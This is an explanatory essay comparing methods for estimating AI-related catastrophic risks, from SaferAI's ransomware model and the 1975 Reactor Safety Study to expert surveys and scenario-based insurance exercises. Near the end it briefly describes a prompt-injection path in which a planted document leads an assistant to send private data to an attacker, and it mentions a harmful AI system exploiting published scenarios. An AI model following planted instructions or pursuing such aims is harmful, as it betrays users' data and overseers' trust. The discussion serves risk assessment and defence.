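Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with a broader Bayesian network proposed by Jackson and others. The network represents the factors that together determine how dangerous AI-assisted attacks are, including the state of the defences, whereas SaferAI's method follows one attack from stage to stage. The network gives the probability that the danger crosses a limit, and a regulator could use that probability to trigger an audit or a pause in a model's release. Because the network includes defences, the regulator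 could also estimate how much a better defence would help. SaferAI's models leave out any improvements that defenders make in response to AI.

The broader network needs many more estimates. If an event depends on three other yes-or-no events, its table needs a probability for each of their 8 combinations. With ten such events, the table needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modeling attackers and defenders who repeatedly adapt to each other.

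Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume their factors are independent and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But ten factors form 45 pairs, and guessing how each pair is related could add more uncertainty than it removes. Adding a common cause, such as the AI model's overall skill, is simpler because it links all the factors at once.

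### Would it be better to ask for the total?

Breaking a risk into stages can make the estimate worse. In their account of the six steps, Murray and colleagues concede that an expert asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on everything she knows about such attacks. If she instead has to estimate particular ways of getting in, her estimate will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different attacks, so that the combined stages don't describe any attack that could happen.

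Small errors can also compound. An expert who overestimates the criminals' chances by a tenth at each of nine stages will get a product about 2.4 times too high. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, but an expert who is impressed by AI at one stage will probably be impressed by it at the others.

Estimating the total directly avoids these problems, but the result is hard to check or improve. If one expert expects $100 million in damage and another expects $1 billion, they may disagree about how many criminals there are, how much AI helps them or how much an attack costs, and resolving each disagreement takes different evidence. Few people have any experience of the total, whereas someone who investigates break-ins for a living may know quite well how often attackers gain administrator rights. SaferAI's researchers compromise by splitting a stage only when experts would otherwise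 struggle to estimate it.

They also checked one result against outside data. In the scenario without AI, each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If every group in this business earned about the same, criminals worldwide would collect roughly $600 million. That is reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. The check supports the ransom estimate, but it doesn't cover the effects of AI or recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the estimated damage.

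Researchers have made conditional estimates for biological weapons too. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti and Halstead that starts from a hypothetical result, such as AI raising by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti and Halstead then estimate how much more likely this would make a disaster such as an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. With such an estimate, a company knows in advance what a particular trial result would mean. But unless critics can see the steps in between, they can't tell whether to question the number of potential terrorists or the difficulty of spreading the virus.

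### How well do the tests fit the attacks?

Benchmarks are weak evidence for some of the factors. To estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, SaferAI's researchers used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. They reasoned that its cryptography tasks might show how well a model could encrypt a victim's files, which might affect the negotiations. They acknowledge that neither of their two benchmarks was a good match. A test of persuasion seems more relevant, but they had not included one.

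Turning a score into a level of ability is also awkward, because AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best result on BountyBench came from a model that had solved five tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. To find a single level, they added these ranks, which gave 113, and then counted how many tasks, starting from the easiest, had ranks that added up to no more than 113. This gave 14 tasks (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105), so they treated the model as if it could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The model had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

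The difficulty rankings are uncertain. For BountyBench, the researchers relied mainly on an AI model to rank the tasks and asked an expert to check some of them. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, but a puzzle can take a long time merely because it is tedious. In the pilot, one expert gave criminals a 45% chance with a model that could solve the second puzzle and only 40% with one that could solve the third. The third had taken the fastest team almost three times as long, but he thought it needed less creativity.

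Jackson and colleagues recommend designing tests for particular scenarios, and they also welcome more open-ended tests, such as those run on the UK AI Security Institute's "cyber ranges", practice networks for simulated attacks. A test on a realistic network would measure several stages of an attack together, including how success at one affects the next, so experts would have to guess less.

### Checking estimates of rare harms

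The usual way to test a risk model is to compare its estimates with what happens. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is impossible for catastrophes that have never occurred, and that the models are meant to prevent the events that would test them. A period without a catastrophe, such as Claude Opus 4.6's first weeks in public use, helps only a little because it can't rule out rare disasters.

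Ransomware should be much easier to check. The scenario without AI implies about 128 successful attacks a year, and the figures for the best AI of 2025 imply about 280. Luck alone could hardly explain a rise that large. But victims often keep attacks secret, and incident reports rarely show whether the criminals used AI. Costs also vary a great deal for other reasons. The security company Sophos found that the average ransom payment fell by half in a single year, and a drop like that could easily hide an increase due to AI. As more criminals use AI for everyday work, it will also become harder to tell what they could do without it.

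Researchers can still test parts of a model. SaferAI's researchers gave an expert reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that an attentive expert can catch bad estimates in a familiar field. However, the test involved only one reviewer, and his lack of objection to the other nine doesn't prove that they were accurate.

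Another partial test is to vary each input and see how much the result changes. If the total hardly moves when the chance of sending out the data varies between 70% and 90%, that estimate doesn't need much more work. If the total moves from $10 million to $410 million as the number of groups varies, better evidence about that number would help most. The test can't reveal a missing stage or a method of attack that nobody thought of. It also doesn't correct for very rare, very expensive attacks, which the researchers say they probably underestimate because experts find it hard to allow for extreme cases when they estimate an average.

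Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results, as weather forecasters do. Two models' estimates of the damage from ransomware might differ tenfold, but both might still predict that faster software updates would prevent more of it than better backups would. That finding would be useful even if neither total was reliable. The agreement would be weaker evidence, however, if both models relied on the same experts or the same two benchmarks.

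## Do estimates built on expert judgement help decisions or mislead them?

Most inputs to SaferAI's ransomware model are judgements, and anyone estimating a harm that has never happened has to rely on judgement even more. A company or regulator that receives such an estimate needs to know whether it is any better than the same experts' opinions expressed in words.

One of the best arguments for numbers comes from a dispute among nuclear engineers in 1969. E. P. Epler, a safety consultant, warned that a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance, such as the loss of its water supply. All four American manufacturers replied that this was not credible. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the regulator, thought a shutdown system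 would fail about once in 1,000 attempts.

Both sides could have called the failure "very unlikely" and seemed to agree, although their figures differed by a factor of about 400 billion. Experience could also refute either figure. Each plant had such a disturbance about once a year, so with 1,000 reactors the staff's figure implied one failed shutdown every year, while General Electric's figure implied one failure every 400 billion years. Regulators could compare the figures with those for other dangers, or with the staff's informal limit of one in 10 million for any single type of accident.

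General Electric's figure is also a good argument against numbers. It came from qualified engineers and looked very precise, but the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer called it "nonsense". The AEC could dismiss it because it had experts who could produce a competing figure. Someone who saw only General Electric's number could not have known how unreliable it was.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 a study by the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC maintained that such an accident was extremely improbable, but its only evidence was a poll of experts. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, to estimate probabilities as well as consequences. The project took three years and about 60 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, published the results as the *Reactor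 Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Some branches end with the reactor's fuel melting. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken pumps, stuck valves and operators' mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail, so the team could estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened. As in SaferAI's ransomware model, the team multiplied the chances of the steps in a path to get the chance of the path. It examined thousands of paths and combined the probabilities of those that led to a meltdown.

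The Reactor Safety Study estimated that each nuclear reactor had a 1-in-20,000 chance of a meltdown per year, about 50 times the one-in-a-million chance that regulators had been assuming. It also changed ideas about where the danger lay. Engineers had concentrated on a few dramatic accidents, such as the sudden break of a large pipe. According to Wellock, the main contributors to the risk were "seemingly minor events", including small leaks of cooling water, human error and single faults that disabled several systems at once.

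In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen told the AEC that a meltdown with serious health consequences had a probability of one in a million. Wellock considers that estimate badly wrong, which is a little unfair, because the final study estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody and that the chance of an accident killing ten or more people was only 1 in 3 million. Still, the experts had greatly underestimated how often fuel would melt, and they discovered this by breaking the problem into parts.

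### An error range that was too narrow

Rasmussen's team said that their probabilities could be five times too high or too low, which put the yearly chance of a meltdown between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000. The NRC commissioned a review group to assess the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) were certain that the range was too narrow, but could not say by how much, or whether the central estimate was too high or too low.

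The team had lacked data on some failures and had used some incorrect statistical methods. It had also dealt poorly with common causes, which can disable several backups at once. If two pumps each fail independently one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000. If they also share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about 11 times as high. But the team had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which would make the estimate too high.

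Lewis and colleagues were especially critical of the Executive Summary, the part that most politicians and members of the public read. According to the summary, 100 reactors had a one in a million chance each year of killing 1,000 people, the same as the chance of a meteor doing so by hitting an American population centre. Wellock traces these comparisons to an AEC commissioner interested in the study's public relations value. The comparisons set well-documented risks, such as plane crashes, beside a calculation whose accuracy nobody knew.

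In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticism. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the study's figures to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. This distinction makes sense because, if the team had overrated the reliability of every pump by the same amount, the total would be wrong but the ranking of accidents involving pumps might hardly change.

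Outsiders could easily miss the distinction. Science News headlined its 1979 story *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC*. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history from the NRC, quotes an official who recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect on the staff".

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, fuel partly melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that mechanical malfunctions had started it and human errors had made it much worse. The reactor had lost cooling water through a small opening left by a stuck valve. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important, so the accident restored the study's reputation.

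The accident supports the team's ranking of dangers better than its estimate of the total risk. American commercial reactors had operated for about 400 reactor-years by then. At the team's estimate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 years per reactor, the chance of at least one was about 2%, compared with about 33% if the true rate was 1 in 1,000. So the accident, if it counts as a meltdown, is some evidence that the estimate was too low, though a single event can't settle the question.

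The study's defenders thought the estimate had held up well. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with the estimate, but it assessed the chance of a small release of radioactivity, not of melted fuel. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the electricity industry's research institute argued that the study's results probably overstated the risk and at worst understated it by a factor of less than four. Even at four times the estimated rate, the chance of a meltdown by March 1979 would have been only about 8%.

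Engineers could see the danger of small failures without numbers. General Electric had argued in the 1960s that regulators were overlooking them. Rasmussen's team added an estimate of how much these failures mattered compared with everything else. This was the study's most useful result, but it received less attention than the study's least reliable number, and the NRC was slow to use it. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues warned that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect the findings on small leaks and human error.

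### Numbers with no method behind them

Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves, but forecasters who estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction have no comparable data. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on such forecasts. They reposted the essay in 2026, when the forecasts were attracting more attention than ever.

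They consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar events, as an insurer counts car accidents, but no past event is much like losing control of a superhuman AI. She can calculate the probability from a theory, as scientists partly do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for technological progress and politics. Or she can offer her own judgement and point to her record on other questions.

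Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a forecaster's good track record proves little about the accuracy of their estimates for rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

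That total is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, luck would affect both alike, and one or two thousand events with true probabilities below 1% should be enough. Someone who studies phishing emails could collect that many, but nobody could for extinction or even for epidemics started by terrorists.

Experts also disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave a median of 0.38%. Participants had months to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the estimates are too high, partly because the field attracts people who already worry about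 AI.

Their greatest concern is how politicians use the numbers. Experts express a vague fear as a percentage, which politicians then treat as a vague impression with seemingly scientific support. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Experts were bewildered, since 15% is an enormous probability for such a disaster. Stating the number achieves little if people take 15% to mean the risk is low.

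In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track whose predictions come true. This is a good defence of forecasts about next year's AI models, and Narayanan and Kapoor also find such forecasts useful. But it doesn't support forecasts of extinction, because no one could check the result.

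One of the essay's readers gave a better reply, that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this too is a judgement about something without precedent. They advise governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked whether the policies should also be worthwhile if the risk were high. A government that doesn't put a probability on the risk still has to guess at it when choosing policies.

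### From extinction to ransomware

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to forecasts of existential risk in public policy. They accept that such forecasts may help companies make private decisions, and they do not object to forecasting in general. Their argument therefore does not cover an estimate of ransomware damage, but their three tests are still useful for examining one.

Some parts of such an estimate are better supported than others. Past incidents provide evidence about what an attack costs. The sequence of stages is a simple theory of how an attack works, and an expert can dispute any part of it. The estimated effect of a new AI model is much closer to pure judgement, because nobody has yet seen criminals use the model. But attacks are common, so better though incomplete evidence should arrive within a year or two.

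The risk of a biological attack is harder to estimate, because few groups have ever attempted one and a government can't wait for a series of attacks to correct its estimate. The assumed number of attackers might be wrong by a factor of 100, and a careful laboratory trial of the AI model can't make up for that error.

Even so, critics can examine the steps in a published model, but not the reasoning behind a bare "5%". The Breakthrough Journal, which is also sceptical of extinction forecasts, calls for such scrutiny of the pathways and mathematics behind claims about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' average answers.

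### What 272 experts believed

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) went further in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by collecting reasons as well as numbers. They ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, using a list of 24 types of AI risk compiled at MIT. Experts rated only the types they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

For each type, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts then saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and could revise their own answers twice.

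Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave an average probability of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 types. The average was highest for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both averages fell to 12%, but the average for every type stayed above 5%.

These averages hide a great deal of disagreement. The experts rated overall severity fairly similarly, but their probabilities of catastrophe differed sharply, especially for harms with no historical record. Saeri and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely they measured the average opinion, not how uncertain the risk is. If half of a 100-person panel answered 1% and the other half 42%, the average would also be 21.5%, with an interval of about 17.5% to 25.5%, even though nobody gave an answer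 near 21.5%.

The definition of catastrophe covers very different events. If preventing one death is worth about $10 million, roughly the value that American regulators use, a million deaths are 100 times as bad as a loss of $100 billion. An expert who added up losses over the five years could also reach $100 billion from cybercrime costing $20 billion a year, without expecting any single disaster. A 20% chance of "catastrophe" might therefore be much less alarming than a 20% chance of a million deaths.

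Combining the 18 probabilities would also be a mistake, because the types overlap. An AI model that helped to make a biological weapon could belong to two of them, and the same failure might cause several kinds of harm. Treating the types as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if each had a probability of 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined risk, and they warn against inferring it.

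They also acknowledge that people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Twenty percent of the 826 people they invited by email or through colleagues completed the survey. They describe the results as a summary of beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. Yet they also say that many systems of risk regulation would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. An engineer might compare such a limit with the measured failure rates of aircraft parts, but comparing it with an average opinion treats the opinion as more than a belief.

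The survey is good evidence that many specialists take these dangers seriously and expect affordable precautions to reduce them. It doesn't reliably show which danger is worst, because the average severity ratings of the top five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. It also doesn't show whether a company should release a particular model, because its questions didn't cover specific models.

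### What people understand by "unlikely"

Verbal estimates are based on no better method than numerical ones, though assessors who distrust such numbers may prefer words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". In his essay "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964), Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Readers at the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

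Official definitions differ too. In Australia's apple study, "unlikely" meant a probability of 5% to 30%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the word for anything up to 33%, and American intelligence agencies use it for 20% to 45%. A 10% chance is therefore "unlikely" on the Australian scale but "very unlikely" on the American one.

Publishing definitions of probability words only partly prevents readers from misinterpreting them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people to put numbers on the probability words in sentences from an IPCC report. The participants could consult the official definitions, but many gave numbers that contradicted them, and their answers varied with their views on climate change. In a later study in 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people generally placed the words closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing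 the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

Describing the frequency of rare harms in words can mislead people badly. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told 120 heart patients about two side effects of a common medicine. Some patients read a word for how often a side effect occurred, and others read a percentage. All then estimated how likely it was.

| Side effect | Word | Actual rate | Average estimate after reading the word | Average estimate after reading the rate |
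|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | Common | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | Rare | 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

Patients who read that pancreatitis was "rare" overestimated its likelihood by a factor of 450. Those who read "0.04%" still overestimated it by a factor of about 50, but their estimates were much closer. An AI company that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" can expect some readers to imagine a chance of one in five and others one in a million.

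Expressing probabilities in words instead of numbers also discards information that forecasters have. Friedman and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts of political events and rounded each number to match a common verbal category. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. However, the forecasts were about events whose outcomes were soon known, such as elections, so the result doesn't show that anyone can make equally fine distinctions about AI catastrophes.

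Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran experiments with national security professionals to test whether numbers distort decisions. Those given numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those given verbal estimates. This is evidence against the worry that numbers make decision makers reckless. But professionals who had to produce numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially those with poor judgement. Organisations might therefore benefit from asking for numbers and having someone else challenge them.

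### When a range is enough

An assessor who has little evidence can give a range instead of a single figure. Suppose she would pay up to 2 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an attack happens this year, but would not sell one for less than 10 cents. Her probability is from 2% to 10%, and she has no reason to prefer any one figure in between. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. The range avoids the false precision of "6%" but still rules out 0.01% and 50%.

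Even a wide range can be useful, depending on where it lies, although people often object that an honest range would be too wide to help. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a safeguard that would completely prevent an attack costing $1 billion. To minimise its expected costs, it should buy the safeguard whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%.

| Probability of an attack | Expected loss without the safeguard | Should the company buy it? |
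|---|---|---|
| 2% to 80% | $20 million to $800 million | Yes |
| 0.1% to 0.8% | $1 million to $8 million | No |
| 0.9% to 1.1% | $9 million to $11 million | The range doesn't settle it |

The best choice is clear under the widest range in the table but not under the narrowest. This supports Lewis and colleagues' advice that analysts with poor data should state upper and lower limits when they can, without pressure to quantify anything further. Comparing the ranges also helps analysts decide what to study next. For this decision, research to narrow the first range would waste money, and in the third case the options are so closely matched that either would be reasonable.

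The objection is much stronger when a range is wide and includes the point at which the decision would change. The AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction, from 0.25% to 12%, would not settle whether it was above a limit of 1%. A cautious regulator could act on the upper end, but then anyone could justify a restriction by imagining a worse case. If the regulator waited for the lower end to exceed the limit, it might act too late.

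The ends of a range are also judgements. Rasmussen's team gave a range, and the review group found it too narrow. Australia's assessors gave a range for "negligible", and New Zealand showed that the result depended on the range's upper end. A very wide range is less open to this criticism, but a range of 0% to 100% gives decision-makers no information.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different difficulty with ranges of probability in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010). Suppose someone's probability for an event runs from 10% to 80%, and she is offered two bets. The first pays her $15 if the event happens and costs her $10 if it doesn't. The second costs her $10 if the event happens and pays her $15 if it doesn't. Each bet looks good at one end of her range and bad at the other, so she might turn down both, even though taking both would earn her $5 whatever happened. A regulator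 could make the same mistake by judging related safeguards one at a time, and could avoid it by considering them together.

When a range of risk estimates includes the acceptable limit, reporting a single figure gives a definite answer but hides a choice about how cautious to be. With a range of 0.25% to 12% and a limit of 1%, an assessor who reports the 3% median makes the risk look unacceptable, while one who reports the lower end makes it look acceptable. If the assessor reports the whole range, the official responsible for the decision has to say which errors would be worse and why.

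## How can scenarios and probabilities be combined?

A numerical range can express doubt only about harms that someone has thought of. Someone who has studied every known form of ransomware may still miss a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet. Writing scenarios can help people think of such harms, but a frightening scenario doesn't show how much attention the danger deserves. Several methods therefore have people describe possible harms in words and then put numbers on some or all of them.

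### Harms that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the hardest part of assessing advanced AI comes before anyone assigns a probability. Regulators assessing a new drug mostly know what could go wrong. Doctors can recognise and measure liver damage, for example, so the task is to find out how often the drug causes it. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a harder situation, in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. With advanced AI, people can't even complete the list, a situation Carpenter and colleagues call deep ambiguity.

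They sort catastrophes into three groups. Observed events have already happened. Imagined events have not, but someone has described them in enough detail to study. Unimagined events are possible, but nobody has described them. As long as people keep good records, an event can move from unimagined to imagined to observed, but not back. If people waited long enough, they would observe every possible catastrophe, but they would have to live through each one. People write scenarios to discover some of them earlier.

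The alternative, relying on the past, leads people to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that could happen. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem.

### From a story to an estimate

The precedent is an American exercise in which insurers must estimate, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Each insurer estimates its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical claims.

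Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI, with probabilities added. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurance firm or a non-profit organisation, writes a detailed scenario and sends it to a separate group of underwriters, who judge how likely and how costly a loss is before an insurer agrees to cover it. The underwriters estimate the chance of the event over a set period and the losses if it happens. They also update their estimates for the kinds of event that have already occurred. The agency combines the estimates into a summary for decision-makers, publishes it with the scenario and starts work on the next scenario.

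In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars, which 5,000 people use before the system shuts down. The scenario includes points at which someone could have prevented the attack. For instance, the developer might have noticed the terrorist's questions, and security agencies might then have checked laboratories for the materials. A scenario can therefore suggest a useful safeguard even if its probability estimate is wrong. It can also cover dangers that have not yet occurred, whereas SaferAI's researchers favoured attacks that were already common.

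### What one more scenario adds

Insurers often treat catastrophes as a random number of losses, each of random size. If N events happen in a given period and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses they cause, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

In the simplest version, events arrive at a constant average rate and one event doesn't make another more likely. The expected yearly loss is the average number of events a year multiplied by the average loss per event. Carpenter and colleagues calculate this product separately for observed and imagined events, then add the two. They call the sum a "process-knowable risk estimate" because it includes only the dangers that the procedure has identified.

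Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-assisted attacks on companies happen twice a year and cost $50 million each. A scenario writer describes an attack on the power grid, which has never happened. Underwriters estimate that such an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion.

| | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: attacks on companies | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
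| Imagined: attack on the grid | 0.01 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Combined estimate | | | $300 million |

One scenario triples the expected loss and raises the standard deviation, a measure of how much losses vary from year to year, from about $71 million to about $2 billion.

An analyst who used only past events would report $100 million, and she would probably find no reason in her records to doubt it. Even if the underwriters are right about the grid, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without such an attack. Carpenter and colleagues allow that she might think of the danger anyway. If she has a one-in-four chance of doing so, her estimate will on average be (1 − 0.25) × $200 million = $150 million below the combined one. They expect the formal procedure to be most valuable in its early rounds, because the gap shrinks over time if she gets better at imagining dangers without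 it.

The comparison favours scenarios by design, because it measures the analyst's error against the combined estimate and not against the truth. If the real chance of a grid attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, the true expected loss is $102 million. The analyst who ignored the grid is wrong by $2 million, while the combined estimate is wrong by $198 million. In this part of the paper, Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume these errors average out to zero. The mathematics shows how adding an imagined event changes the total, but not whether it makes the total more accurate.

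Someone must also decide which scenarios describe the same danger. The paper's formulas average the scenarios within each type, then add the averages for different types. Two scenarios about the grid, each with an expected loss of $200 million a year, would add $200 million to the annual total if they count as one type and $400 million if they count as two.

Very specific scenarios are harder to combine with probabilities. The chance of a bomb at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. A government would want to know the chance of a similar bomb in any large city, so an underwriter has to decide which details to ignore. Carpenter and colleagues recognise this difficulty but do not resolve it.

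### Keeping writers and underwriters apart

People who have spent weeks making a disaster believable will struggle to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want one group to write the scenarios and another to estimate their probabilities, so that underwriters can read a horrifying scenario and still give it a very low probability. This separation matters most for what they call a "red line event", one with an expected loss so large that a regulator would ban or delay an AI system.

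Separating the underwriters from the writers doesn't help if the underwriters are just as anxious. One inflated estimate could then push the total over the regulator's limit. This is more likely in the early rounds, when few other estimates dilute it.

Detailed scenarios may also lead underwriters to overestimate probabilities. In "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the first group's question also covered floods caused by a California earthquake. Carpenter and colleagues want detailed scenarios, and the detail does help underwriters estimate losses. An agency could reduce the problem by asking for the probability of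 the general type of event before showing anyone the scenario.

The American exercise is weak evidence for the full procedure because it shows that companies can estimate their losses from an imaginary disaster, but not that they can estimate how likely one is. As Carpenter and colleagues note, insurers in the exercise mainly have to report their losses. An insurer can work out much of the answer from its records of which buildings it covers in central Atlanta, but it has no similar records for calculating the chance of an AI-assisted attack. The paper reports no trial of its own and suggests trying the method as the best way to find out whether it is useful.

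Even a successful programme would miss some dangers, which the paper treats as outside its model. Officials who have read 100 scenarios might wrongly conclude that they have seen every danger. Two teams working separately could roughly estimate how many are missing. If one team lists 40 types of danger, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists, a rule that ecologists use to count animals suggests about 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 types in all, of which the teams have found 50. But people with similar training tend to think of the same dangers, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Carpenter and colleagues recommend diverse teams because people tend to imagine events that resemble those they already know.

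Terrorists could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system with harmful aims might use them to choose a method that nobody has prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret from such systems, although secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

### Starting from the AI system

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, search for dangers more systematically. They adapt the methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, but replace the list of pumps and valves with a list of "aspects" of an AI system:

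- capabilities, such as planning
- specialist knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning whatever allows the system to act, such as internet access
- the areas of life that it could damage, such as public health

Assessors imagine each aspect on the list at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged, and consider what harm would become possible. They look for harm from competence, such as a well-planned cyberattack, and from incompetence, such as a serious misreading of data at a power station. They can also examine combinations of aspects. For example, good reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network might together make possible an attack that would fail if any one were missing.

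This approach sacrifices depth for breadth. Wisakanto and colleagues defend the choice by saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one.

For each danger, the assessors trace a path from the system to the harm. In one example, an AI assistant can add outside documents to the collection it consults. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors can also work backwards from a harm, such as a long power cut, to the abilities and access needed to cause it.

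Assessors can estimate the chance of each step in a scenario and multiply the estimates, as SaferAI's researchers do. Test results can inform the estimate for a single step. If red-teamers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor can use that figure to estimate how often attackers would do so, after considering how closely the test resembles a real attack. The assessor records the evidence, the assumptions and how much the result would change if the assumptions were wrong.

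### Bands and a report card

The final estimates go into bands. Most of the likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, such as from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 over the period of the assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues define six levels of severity for deaths, financial loss, environmental damage and several other kinds of harm.

| Severity level | Minimum number of deaths |
|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 |
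| Tragic | 20 |
| Severe | 700 |
| Devastating | 40,000 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million |

A matrix then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, with the same kind of ranking errors as other matrices. For example, a 1-in-20,000 chance of 3 million deaths gets a 4, while a 1-in-50 chance of 25 deaths gets a 5, even though the expected number of deaths is 300 times as high in the first case (150 versus 0.5).

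The report card shows the highest risk level that assessors found for each group of aspects, and the highest overall. If team members disagree, they compare their reasons, revise their estimates and then enter the highest one that remains. Using the highest level prevents averaging from hiding a serious danger, but it also means that larger teams will tend to produce higher ratings, because they are more likely to include someone with an extreme view.

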